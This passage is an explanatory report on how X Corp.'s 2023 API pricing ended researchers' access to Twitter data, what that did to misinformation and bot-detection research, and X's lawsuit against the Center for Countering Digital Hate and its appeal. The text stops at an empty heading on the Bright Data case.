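# X Corp.'s API paywall and the loss of researcher data access

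## What access did researchers have to Twitter, and how did it end?

Twitter is a social network, opened in 2006, where people publish short posts, most of them visible to anyone. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. X Corp. now runs it. Until 2023, university researchers could download its public posts in very large numbers, free or nearly so, while other big platforms shared little. Stokel-Walker (2023) reported in *Twitter’s $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* that more than 17,500 academic papers had used Twitter data since 2020. These included much of the research on online misinformation. In the first half of 2023, the company ended this access and began charging a price that few research groups could pay.

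Researchers got the posts through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. A researcher's program sends a query in a fixed format, such as a search for every public post with the word "vaccine" between two dates, and Twitter's servers return the matching posts as structured records, with the time, the account and the number of likes. Scraping collects the same posts by loading the web pages that a human visitor would see and copying the text. The platform meters its API and can switch it off for any user. Scraping doesn't require the platform's cooperation, but a scraper breaks when the page layout changes, and it usually breaches the site's terms.

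Although anyone can read a public post, researchers need special access because most of their questions concern proportions. To learn what share of the posts about an election repeat a false claim, a researcher needs all the posts on the subject or a random sample of them, and a person scrolling through the site sees neither. Allem (2023), in *One scientist breaks down how Twitter's decision to start charging money*, compared Twitter to a "massive focus group". Allem's public-health laboratory had collected more than 80 million observations over a decade, on subjects from teenagers' use of e-cigarettes to misinformation about COVID-19.

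### Access before 2023

Twitter released its first API in September 2006, according to Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023). *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* (Bastos, 2025) describes the gaps in each of the several APIs that followed. One returned only the latest 3,200 posts of any user. The search API covered roughly the past seven days, and incompletely. The streaming API delivered up to 1% of all posts live but no earlier ones, so a researcher who started collecting the day after a riot got none of the posts made during it. Researchers could also buy the Decahose, a live 10% sample, for about $500 a month, the figure in ABC 17 News' *Academic researchers blast Twitter’s data paywall as ‘outrageously expensive’*.

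The academic track, which Twitter opened on 26 January 2021, removed the worst of these limits. *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API* (Tornes, 2021) set out Twitter's terms. Approved researchers could search the full archive of public posts, previously open only to paying customers, free of charge. They could also collect 10 million posts a month, twenty times the standard allowance. Applicants had to be at an academic institution, at any level from master's student to professor, and have a defined, non-commercial project. Twitter reviewed each application by hand. Undergraduates, independent researchers and nonprofits did not qualify.

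With the archive open, researchers could start from an outcome and work backwards. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. One team found accounts posting against COVID-19 vaccines, then collected their earlier posts to see what else they had discussed and where they leaned politically. Another reconstructed how a false terrorism alarm at London's Oxford Circus had spread in 2017. In *Appeal to Twitter* (2023), Floridi, Morley and Juneja listed hate speech, political campaigns and voter suppression among the subjects that their institute, the Oxford Internet Institute, had studied with Twitter data.

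Pfeffer and colleagues also tested how complete the results were. They used ten accounts to publish 3,400 posts containing a random string of characters, and a search for the string returned every post. In a second test, they used a 10% live sample they had kept from twenty online outrages of 2011 to 2014. The sample held 165,267 posts, which implies about 1.65 million in the original flow, but an archive search for the same episodes in March 2022 returned 799,033. Users had deleted or hidden the rest, or the accounts were gone. An archive search therefore returns only posts still available on the day of the search, and a researcher's stored copy may hold posts that nobody can retrieve again.

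### The shutdown of 2023

On 2 February 2023, Twitter's developer team announced that free API access would end on 9 February. Musk added that the company might charge $100 a month, Hendrix (2023) reported in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*. Twitter did not keep to the deadline; on 8 February it announced a new free tier and a paid basic one, and on 17 February it postponed the launch without giving a date. In a letter of 17 March, three members of Congress set out this sequence and asked Musk, among other things, whether approved academics would keep equivalent access (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2023).

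Twitter told academics in February that their free track would end, and Computing's *Twitter confirms* put the price of keeping the same access at $100 a month. That figure was far too low. On 29 March the company published its new tiers, and Twitter (2023) gave the details in an email to developers. Free accounts could publish 1,500 posts a month and read none. The Basic tier cost $100 a month and let a user read 10,000 posts. Anyone who needed more had to apply for the Enterprise tier, which cost from $42,000 to $210,000 a month. The old plans would close by 29 April. For academics, Twitter wrote, "we are looking at new ways to continue serving this community", and until then they could choose among the same tiers as everyone else. A year later X still listed no academic tier.

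Academic accounts lost access at different times. Floridi and colleagues found the old academic access still working on 4 April 2023. By 31 May, when The Verge published *Twitter just closed the book on academic research*, Twitter was cutting off users who did not pay, though some academic accounts lasted into June. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University, whose earlier work on political conversation Twitter had funded, told The Verge that she had stopped studying the platform for the time being.

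### What the tiers cost

X later added a Pro tier between Basic and Enterprise. It cost $5,000 a month for 1 million posts, according to the vendor guide *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026* (2026). htxt reported that the lowest Enterprise plan covered 50 million posts. The table's figure for the highest plan follows from a comparison in an open letter of 3 April 2023 by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of academics, journalists and civil society groups.

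| Plan | Price per month | Posts a user could read per month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic track (2021–2023) | free | 10 million |
| Free (from March 2023) | free | none |
| Basic | $100, later $200 | about 10,000 |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| Enterprise, lowest | $42,000 | 50 million |
| Enterprise, highest | $210,000 | about 200 million |

Until spring 2023, a project collecting 10 million posts a month would have paid nothing. After that, the Basic tier would have supplied a thousandth of those posts, so collecting one month's worth would have taken 83 years. The Pro tier, introduced later, would have supplied a tenth for $60,000 a year. Only the Enterprise tier would have covered them all, at $504,000 a year, and the project would have used a fifth of the volume it paid for.

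Groups that had bought the Decahose, which supplied roughly a billion posts a month, were no better off. The Coalition calculated that the most expensive Enterprise plan offered 80% fewer posts than the Decahose at about 400 times the price. That makes each post about 2,000 times as expensive.

In 2026 X stopped offering flat plans to new customers and began charging by use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Its July 2026 price list charged half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile. This helps small projects. A student who needs 100,000 posts pays $500, where the old tiers would have required a $5,000 subscription. Large projects gain little, because as of late November 2026 X capped pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month. That many posts cost $15,000 and are less than a third of what the academic track provided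 for free. The project with 10 million posts would owe $50,000 at the list rate, but because it exceeds the cap, it would again need Enterprise, for which X publishes no price and quotes each customer separately. Researchers who qualify under EU law have a separate route.

### Deletion, scraping and AI training

In May 2023 Twitter told institutions that unless they signed a new contract at $42,000 a month, they must "expunge all Twitter data stored and cached in your systems". Techdirt's *Twitter Demands Academics Who Won’t Pay $42k/Month Delete Any Twitter Data* (2023) quoted this from an email seen by the British newspaper the i. Researchers had 30 days from the end of their agreement to delete the data and had to send screenshots as proof. Their Decahose contracts already required deletion, so Twitter was acting within the terms. But renewal had once cost as little as a couple of hundred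 dollars a month, and at that price the clause had probably mattered little. The current pay-per-use contract similarly requires customers to delete everything when their agreement ends and to give X evidence of this within ten business days of a request.

A researcher who deletes a dataset can no longer show the evidence behind a published finding, as the Swiss research magazine Horizons pointed out. A partial remedy is that X lets academics share unlimited lists of post ID numbers for non-commercial research, so another team can fetch the posts again. But for 10 million posts, that team would now pay $50,000 at the list rate, and the monthly cap would stretch the work into a fourth month. The team would also recover only the posts that are still online. When Pfeffer and colleagues re-collected posts from decade-old episodes, they got back less than half.

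The company also restricted scraping, which might have replaced the lost API access. In mid-2023 it limited how many posts people could read on the site, and some users saw the error message "rate limit exceeded". The limits also affected scrapers, which load pages as users do. Musk called the limits temporary and blamed AI companies for "scraping vast amounts of data" (Fortune, 2023). New terms of service followed on 29 September 2023. TechRadar's *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping* (2023) reports that the old terms banned scraping but allowed crawling, the automated loading of pages that search engines rely on, if crawlers followed the site's published rules. The new terms prohibit both, for any purpose, without X's prior written consent. The European Commission later cited the ban in its case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

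In November 2024, X introduced fixed damages for breaches of its terms, which it can claim without proving its actual loss. Telman (2024) drew attention to the provision in *Twitter’s New Liquidated Damages Clause*. Anyone who views more than a million posts in 24 hours in breach of the terms owes $15,000 per million, three times the 2026 API price for the same number of posts. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, called the clause disturbing and asked X to reverse it. The clause was still in the terms that took effect on 9 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents.

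Since September 2023, X's privacy policy has allowed the company to train AI models on its users' data, but in June 2025 X barred API customers from using posts to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model", meaning the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train large*, read the ban as a way to protect the commercial value of the posts, which X could use itself or sell to chosen partners.

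### X's reasons and the researchers' reply

The pricing tiers fit poorly with Musk's first explanation, that "scammers & opinion manipulators" were abusing the API. Publishing posts, which bots need to do, stayed free up to 1,500 a month, and the tiers instead made it expensive to read posts, which research requires. The limit may have hampered the busiest bots, but many never used the API. Kai-Cheng Yang, who led the development of the bot-detection tool Botometer, told Hendrix that black-market sellers run simulated Android phones that operate the Twitter app directly. Yang expected the change to do most harm to the people who hunt for bots. Scammers were also unlikely to use the academic track, which involved named institutions and manual review.

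The company's need for money is a better reason for the charge. Allem noted that it was seeking revenue to reverse a financial slide, and in 2021 Tornes had counted academics among the largest groups of API users, so serving them presumably cost something. Libby Hemphill of the University of Michigan told Hendrix that she understood the need to earn money from the data but objected to a week's notice. In an open letter that Nieman Lab printed in full, the Coalition objected to the size of the charge. The signatories wrote that the prices "will devastate public interest research", listed over 250 projects at risk, and complained that Twitter had consulted nobody, although it had an advisory board of academics for that purpose. They also argued that a company with so much influence on public life owes the public independent scrutiny. That argument does not settle who should pay for the servers.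 But a need for revenue justifies a fee that universities can afford, and a fee of $42,000 a month mostly drives them away without earning anything.

Data collection by AI companies, which became a prominent complaint in the summer of 2023, explains the reading limits and the scraping ban much better than it explains the end of the academic track. Academic users had a monthly cap and a non-commercial licence, and the terms already forbade them to pass on complete datasets. In 2025, X needed only a single line in a contract to bar API customers from training models. The measures against AI companies still affect researchers, because they block scraping for everyone, and Floridi and colleagues recalled that many researchers had relied on scraping services before the academic track existed. Read literally, the 2025 clause also stops a researcher from fine-tuning an existing language model on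 X posts to recognise hate speech in them.

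## What did the loss of access do to research?

The fullest count of disrupted projects comes from a survey that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran in September 2023 at the request of Reuters. The Coalition emailed its members and several mailing lists for academics who study social media or political communication, and 167 academic and civil society researchers answered. Dang wrote for Reuters that they reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were still running, though some of those researchers expected trouble collecting fresh data. Most respondents blamed the API changes for cancelled or paused work, and a majority also feared being sued. One stalled project was about child safety on X.

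Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas, who helped run the survey, discussed it in the Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023). Reddit was the most popular new platform, followed by TikTok and YouTube.

The survey shows that more than 100 projects were in trouble, but not what share of all Twitter research they made up. People who had lost a project had more reason to reply than people who hadn't, and the Coalition had campaigned against the new prices. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) cites a survey as evidence that 60% of Twitter-based projects stalled, ended or moved. This is probably the same survey, since 104 affected projects is 62% of 167. If so, the 60% applies only to those who chose to answer the emailed survey.

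### Publication counts

In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues (2024) searched for research using Twitter data and found 27,453 studies since 2006, with 13% fewer in 2023 than in 2022. They searched eight databases for papers, dissertations and preprints whose title, abstract or keywords combined "Twitter" with "data", "API" or "dataset", and left out those that mentioned a survey. They checked at least 50 results per database by hand, and 80% to 97% of these used or examined Twitter data.

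The revised version of *RIP Twitter API*, from October 2025, counts 33,306 studies up to 2024 and no longer shows that 13% fall in 2023. The team's earlier count ran only to 12 December 2023, and databases keep adding a year's papers well after the year has ended. In the revised version, the number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2022, rose 0.6% in 2023 and fell 13% in 2024.

Even the corrected figures understate the loss, because researchers often publish a year or more after collecting their data. Most studies published in 2023, and many from 2024, probably used posts downloaded while access was free. Murtfeldt and colleagues expected the decline to continue.

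The same lag means the paywall can't explain the earliest part of the slowdown. In *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics*, Smith, Gould and Manley (2025) examined 1,409 urban-research papers that used social media data and found that Twitter's share began falling in 2022, before the paywall. They leave the cause open and mention waning interest in the platform as one possibility. The pandemic had also inflated the peak. *A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024*, which covers 59 journals, found that COVID-19 was the most common topic and that social media research declined between 2022 and 2024, with the drop coming from Twitter and Facebook studies. All three counts stop at the end of 2024, when researchers still had plenty of old data to publish from.

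### Bot detection

Bot detection suffered more than most fields because bot operators adapt to avoid detection, so researchers need current accounts to test a detector properly. They usually label a sample of accounts as human or automated, train a model on features such as wording and posting times, and test it on other accounts. Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, reviewed 49 publications and concluded that nobody can reliably verify a detector's performance on X without up-to-date data. Botometer, the best performer in a 2022 comparison of four detectors, now works only on historical data. Lukito told CJR that Musk had quoted Botometer when arguing about the number of bots on Twitter.

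Old labelled datasets are a poor replacement for new data. In the 2022 comparison, which used 20 public datasets, the detectors did well on the data they were built for and lost accuracy on the rest. Another study that Rodič describes, by Hays and colleagues, found that on several popular datasets a few simple rules did almost as well as the most advanced models. The rules worked because they picked up how each dataset had been put together, which tells a researcher little about bots in general. So the field already had a data problem before 2023, and the paywall took away the obvious remedy of collecting new samples. Papers on bot detection still appear, but a high accuracy score on a dataset from 2019 is weak evidence that the detector would catch a bot on X today.

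### The advertising audit

Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou lost their access while they were still collecting data for *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2024). Twitter allowed sexual content in ordinary posts but banned it in advertisements, and they wanted to know whether it enforced the ban. Twitter had no public library of ads, so they used the live 1% sample of all posts, which included a field recording the application that created each post, and counted posts made with Twitter's advertising tools as ads. Between July and December 2022 they gathered about 598 million posts, of which 34,606 were ads.

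Nearly 38% of the ads broke the rule on sexual content. When the team looked up every ad again two weeks later, about 63% of the offending ones had gone. Twitter acted much less on Japanese ads than on Arabic or Indonesian ones.

The collection ended when the team's academic account lost the live stream. The data stop about two months after Musk took over, so they can't show whether enforcement later improved or got worse. Anyone who pays for access can still use the method, but only about one in 17,000 posts in the sample was an ad. At that rate, a random million posts, the monthly allowance of the $5,000 Pro tier, would contain about 58 ads.

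### Questions about misinformation

To measure how fast and far a false story spreads, a researcher needs every post that carries it, the time of each post and the chain of reposts between them. The researcher also needs the same data for true stories as a comparison. When posts are missing, the chain breaks and one large cascade looks like several small ones. The academic track's near-complete archive search made this work possible.

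A 2018 study by Shao and colleagues, which Rodič summarises, is an example of what researchers could once establish. The team collected 13.6 million posts linking to articles from low-credibility sources between May 2016 and March 2017. Bots made up about 6% of a random sample of the accounts that shared such articles, but they produced 31% of the posts. Collecting as many posts today would cost $68,000 at X's pay-per-use rate of half a cent per post, and it would take five months because pay-per-use is capped at 3 million posts a month. To repeat the analysis, a team would also need a bot detector that works on current accounts.

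Research on events in progress is harder still. Researchers told Dang that they could not work out where false information about the Israel-Gaza war had started or how it had spread. Tim Weninger of the University of Notre Dame said his team was "flying blind" in tracking information operations linked to China. The cheapest paid tier was little help because nobody can generalise from so few posts, Lukito told CJR.

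Outsiders also can't check what X reports about itself. The company has said that 99% of the content users see is "healthy", citing estimates by Sprinklr, a firm that monitors online conversation for brands. Sprinklr declined to confirm the figure to Reuters. An independent team would need a large random sample of posts with their view counts to test the claim.

The loss of access has also made measures against misinformation harder to test. When researchers could see what people posted, they could try out a measure and count what users shared afterward. Without that data, they may have to survey people about what they would share, which the psychologist Gordon Pennycook described to The Verge as "basically hypothetical". He expected technology companies to be unimpressed by such evidence.

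### What researchers use instead

Datasets collected before 2023 remain useful for historical questions if the research team was allowed to keep them. A dataset that has to be downloaded again is less reliable because deletions are not random. Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, points to evidence that collections of emotionally charged or controversial posts decay differently from collections on neutral subjects. A re-collected set of posts about hate speech may therefore be skewed as well as smaller. Researchers also can't use old datasets to study X under its present rules and ranking algorithm.

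Scraping can supply current posts, but it breaches X's terms and captures only what the site displays. Some researchers ask users for their data instead. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes this "data donation" as increasingly viable because of open-source tools for collecting and analysing the donated data. Researchers can then compare a person's activity on the platform with that person's survey answers. But donors are volunteers, and a false story soon spreads beyond them to accounts the researcher can't see.

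The most productive substitute so far has been the field experiment with a browser extension. The extension intercepts posts before X displays them and sends them to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them. The participant sees the new feed after a short delay. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method to move hostile partisan posts up or down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit at once. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design, in which the researchers paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, and used an extension only to record what some of them saw.

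| Experiment | Length and date | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks, summer 2023 | 4,965 | Turning the algorithm on moved political views 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions; turning it off changed nothing measurable |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 10 days, summer 2024 | 1,256 | Feelings towards the other party were 2.1 degrees warmer (on a 100-degree scale) with fewer hostile posts and 2.5 degrees colder with more |
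| Stray and colleagues | 6 months, 2024–2025 | 9,386 | The gap between feelings for one's own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, averaged over all five rankings |

These experiments answer a question that data from the old API could not, because the API returned posts without recording which ones X's algorithm showed to which people or how those people felt afterwards. The effects are small, but the experiments used random assignment, so they provide better evidence of cause than most studies that only counted posts.

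The samples are narrower than their size suggests. All the extensions ran on desktop computers, but many people use X on their phones. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. They had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the hostile posts they added from other participants' feeds. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The dropouts did not differ measurably from those who stayed. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, only 784 of the participants ran the extension at the start, and 599 at the end. None of these methods can trace a story across the platform, because the data omit any post that no participant loaded.

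X also publishes the data behind Community Notes, the programme in which volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Anyone can download the notes and ratings, so researchers can study which posts contributors objected to, how long a note took to appear and whether raters agreed. The files include each post's ID number but not its text or view count. They also leave out false posts that no volunteer wrote a note about, so researchers can't use them to estimate how much misinformation there is.

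Researchers who moved to other platforms found access shrinking there too. Reddit restricted its free API in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for searching public Facebook and Instagram posts. TikTok requires researchers to submit each project for approval. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that official research APIs miss much of what users see.

### Was Twitter over-studied?

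Some researchers had complained for years that their field relied too heavily on Twitter. *How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016) argued that Twitter had become the standard source because its API was convenient, and that neither its popularity nor the quality of its data justified this. In the systematic review of 59 journals, Twitter appears in 51% of the papers that analyse social media data, though only about 21% of Americans use it. YouTube, which about 84% use, appears in 17%. More than four in five papers study only one platform. Rodič adds that the concentration on Twitter left smaller networks more exposed to bots, and even Murtfeldt and colleagues concede that researchers may have relied on the platform too much.

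This is a good objection to treating Twitter users as a stand-in for the public, and the recent growth in YouTube and TikTok studies is welcome for that reason. The objection is a weaker reason not to worry about the paywall. Lukito told CJR that Twitter mattered because politicians, journalists and other public figures were on it, and studying how those people spread a claim doesn't require a representative sample. YouTube data also can't show what happens on X.

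Important work on X has also continued. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation and published it in *Nature*. They found that X's algorithm promotes conservative content and demotes posts from traditional news media. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and those who later turned it off kept following them. Such research can also cost less than the API. Piccardi and colleagues paid each participant $20 for finishing, or about $25,000 in all, less than one month of the cheapest Enterprise plan.

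## Why did X sue the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and why did it lose?

On 31 July 2023, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit with offices in Washington and London that publishes reports on hate speech and misinformation. X accused CCDH of obtaining posts unlawfully and using them to scare off advertisers. The researchers who told the Coalition in September 2023 that they feared a lawsuit had this case in mind. Judge Charles Breyer, of the federal district court in San Francisco, dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, and X appealed. One of X's claims was about scraping public posts, so the outcome matters to anyone who studies X without paying for its API.

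### What CCDH published

X complained about three publications, which Breyer describes in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024). *The Disinformation Dozen*, from March 2021, attributed almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people. A November 2022 article disputed Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen and reported that it had risen in the week he cited. *Toxic Twitter*, from February 2023, examined banned accounts that Musk had reinstated. CCDH estimated that ten of them would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising.

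For *Toxic Twitter*, CCDH used SNScrape, a tool that runs queries through Twitter's search function and saves the results. CCDH collected 9,615 public posts by the ten accounts and described the method in the report. As a nonprofit, it could not have joined the academic track.

The data for the two earlier publications came from Brandwatch, a company whose customers pay to monitor what people post about them. Under a May 2020 contract, X streamed posts to Brandwatch's servers, and Brandwatch promised not to let third parties use them. The European Climate Foundation, a nonprofit in The Hague, was a Brandwatch customer, but CCDH never was. X alleged that the foundation had shared its login with CCDH several times since early 2021, although the foundation's agreement with Brandwatch forbade this. A week after filing the suit, X added the foundation as a defendant.

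No court has tested these allegations. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim.

### What X claimed

| Claim | Against | What X alleged | Why it failed against CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | CCDH's US organisation | It scraped posts, which Twitter's terms forbade | X could not recover the damages it sought |
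| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | All defendants | CCDH used the foundation's login to reach data on Brandwatch's servers | X showed no harm to data or computers |
| Interference with a contract | All defendants | They disrupted Brandwatch's contract with X | CCDH did not cause any breach, and X could not recover the damages |
| Inducing breach of contract | All defendants | They made Brandwatch break that contract | The same two reasons |

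For each of the three claims under California law, X sought "at least tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising. It said at least eight advertisers had stopped spending after seeing CCDH's publications and at least five more had shelved planned campaigns. X also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that is mainly criminal but lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. X said its internal investigation and legal fees had cost more than that.

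X's lawyers told Breyer that the case was about data security. They argued that users expect to be able to change or delete their posts, and that a scraper's copy takes that control away. The complaint focused more on CCDH's conclusions. X called CCDH an activist organisation posing as a research agency, and accused it of cherry-picking posts and wanting platforms to remove people whose views it disliked. The timing also suggests that CCDH's reports prompted the suit. X sued soon after CCDH had accused it of leaving up racist, homophobic and antisemitic posts by paying subscribers, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*.

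### Why the state-law claims failed

CCDH relied on California's anti-SLAPP law (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"). The law lets a defendant ask a judge to strike a claim before the expensive exchange of evidence. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, or from acts that further such speech. The plaintiff must then show that it will probably win.

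X argued that it was suing over a broken contract and illegally accessed data, not the reports. Breyer disagreed, writing that collecting data for a report is newsgathering and that, at the first step, it doesn't matter whether CCDH collected it improperly. X also had to prove damages for each of these claims, and all the damages it listed came from the reports. At a hearing in February 2024, its lawyers conceded that they had alleged no loss X would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the posts but published nothing.

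At the second step, the contract claim failed on damages for two main reasons. The first was that the losses weren't foreseeable. In California, someone who breaks a contract owes only the losses that the parties could reasonably have foreseen when they made it. Breyer cited an English case from 1854, in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft a week late. The carrier did not owe the mill's lost profits, because the owner had never told him that the mill couldn't run without the part. CCDH had accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, three years before Musk bought the company and readmitted banned users. It could not have foreseen that scraping a few thousand posts would lead to an advertising loss in the tens of millions. X replied that its policies warn users of possible changes to those policies. Breyer wrote that this reasoning would make every change foreseeable and eliminate the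 requirement.

The second reason was the First Amendment. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, and plaintiffs can't avoid this test by labeling their claim as something else. X had not sued for defamation, and when asked why, its lawyer answered that "we simply did not bring it".

Breyer used earlier cases about undercover reporting to decide which losses X could recover. After a television network secretly filmed how the grocery chain Food Lion handled food, an appeals court ruled that the chain could not recover its lost sales because they resulted from viewers' reaction to the broadcast. Planned Parenthood could recover its security costs after anti-abortion activists secretly recorded its staff, because it would have needed the security even if the activists had never released the videos. X's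 lost advertising resembled Food Lion's lost sales, so X could not recover it.

The First Amendment reason is more useful to other researchers because the foreseeability argument depended on CCDH having signed up in 2019. A researcher who accepts X's terms today knows who owns the company and how it treats banned accounts.

At the hearing, X offered to amend its complaint to add the costs of staff time (possibly a hundred hours or more), new defences against scraping, and the load on its servers. Breyer accepted that these costs would not raise the same constitutional problem, but he refused to allow the amendment. CCDH had used Twitter's search tool to collect posts that anyone could read, and had published its method, so there was little to investigate. Breyer concluded that if X had spent the money, it did so to protect its image.

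The two claims about Brandwatch's contract also required X to show that CCDH caused Brandwatch to break its promise. But X did not allege that CCDH had persuaded Brandwatch to do anything, and Brandwatch didn't know about the borrowed login. As CCDH's lawyers put it, "the access did not cause the breach, the breach caused the access." X answered that the access was itself the breach. Breyer called this "tortured reasoning", though the distinction is subtle. This dispute did not affect the result, because both claims also sought the same lost advertising revenue.

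### "Punishing the Defendants for their speech"

Breyer wrote on his first page that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He inferred this mostly from X's filings, in which the company attacked CCDH's conclusions at length but avoided calling them defamatory, and demanded a sum large enough to ruin a small nonprofit. He also pointed out that X had sued another watchdog, Media Matters, in November 2023, after Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit" over its reporting on advertisements next to neo-Nazi posts.

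Breyer heard no witnesses on X's motives, so his view of them came from the documents. It also carried less legal weight than the headlines suggested. He noted that the law lets big companies sue small nonprofits if they have a valid claim, and X's claims failed for lack of recoverable damages, whatever its motive. The motive mattered mainly when X asked to amend its complaint, because Breyer suspected that X wanted to prolong the case and make CCDH spend more on its defence.

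### Why the computer-fraud claim failed

The anti-SLAPP law doesn't apply to federal claims, so Breyer dismissed the computer-fraud claim under the ordinary rules. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had limited "loss" under the computer-fraud statute to the cost of technological harm, such as corrupted files. X did not allege that CCDH had altered or deleted anything. The servers CCDH had logged in to belonged to Brandwatch, and the posts on them belonged to the users who wrote them. X's legal fees and its spending to find out what CCDH had seen therefore did not count as loss.

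### What Breyer left undecided

The ruling gives researchers no general right to scrape. CCDH had argued that its use of SNScrape did not breach X's terms and that, if it did, the ban on scraping violated public policy. Breyer ruled on neither argument, because the damages problem was enough to dismiss the claim. He also did not decide whether CCDH had used the Brandwatch login "without authorization", or whether its reports were accurate. He acknowledged that large-scale commercial scraping can overload a website, so a company that could prove such harm would have a stronger case than X did.

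The First Amendment and the anti-SLAPP law give people who scrape public websites and publish newsworthy findings a good defence when a company sues over the effect of those findings, but Breyer did not say that they excuse the scraping itself. Some of CCDH's supporters read the decision more broadly. In a statement issued by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said that the First Amendment and the anti-SLAPP law "protect anyone who scrapes publicly available websites" and publishes newsworthy findings.

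The fixed damages X added to its terms in November 2024 partly address the judge's objection, because users now know in advance what a breach will cost. That weakens any argument that the loss was unforeseeable. But CCDH's 9,615 posts would have been far below the threshold of a million a day, and at X's rate the damages would have been only about $144.

Breyer also dismissed the claims against the European Climate Foundation in a separate order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024).

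### The appeal

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (No. 24-2643). It argued that Breyer had turned "a garden-variety contract- and tort-law case" into a free-speech case, and that CCDH was an activist group trying to damage X's business rather than gather news. In its November 2024 reply brief, excerpted by MLex (2024), X said it had never pleaded defamation or asked for reputational damages. It said it sought only economic losses from broken promises, and wrote that "[t]he First Amendment simply does not apply" to those, MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers* reported.

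X had cited *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) to Judge Breyer. In that case, the Supreme Court let a confidential source sue newspapers that had printed his name after agreeing not to. The source lost his job as a direct result of that breach. X's advertisers, however, reacted to CCDH's report, not to the scraping that X alleged was the breach.

Three civil-liberties organisations, the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute, supported CCDH in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). They defended Breyer's reasoning on damages. X had stressed on appeal that CCDH meant to hurt X's revenue, and they responded with the Supreme Court's holding that a publisher's bad motive doesn't prove it knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood.

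They also asked the court to go further than Breyer had. California courts refuse to enforce a contract term when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, and they have refused to enforce an agreement not to report securities violations to investigators. The organisations argued that a scraping ban should also be unenforceable against journalists or researchers who speak on matters of public interest. This argument would come closest to giving researchers a right to scrape, but judges would have to decide who counts as a public-interest researcher. The organisations excluded firms that scrape posts for police surveillance software, but X called CCDH an activist group, which shows how easily a company could dispute that a group qualifies.

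The brief's computer fraud argument relied on the Ninth Circuit's own decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Facebook users had let a company called Power log in with their accounts, against Facebook's terms. The court held that breaking the terms was not enough for liability, and that Power's access became unauthorised only after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. X did not allege that it had sent CCDH anything similar. The organisations warned that if breaking the terms were enough, families who share a streaming password could be committing a federal crime. The precedent fits CCDH's case well, though a platform could avoid it by sending such a letter.

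The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 30 September 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of X's claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The case was still undecided in early December 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. If the judges uphold the dismissal on damages alone, they need not decide whether researchers may scrape.

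### The Bright Data case

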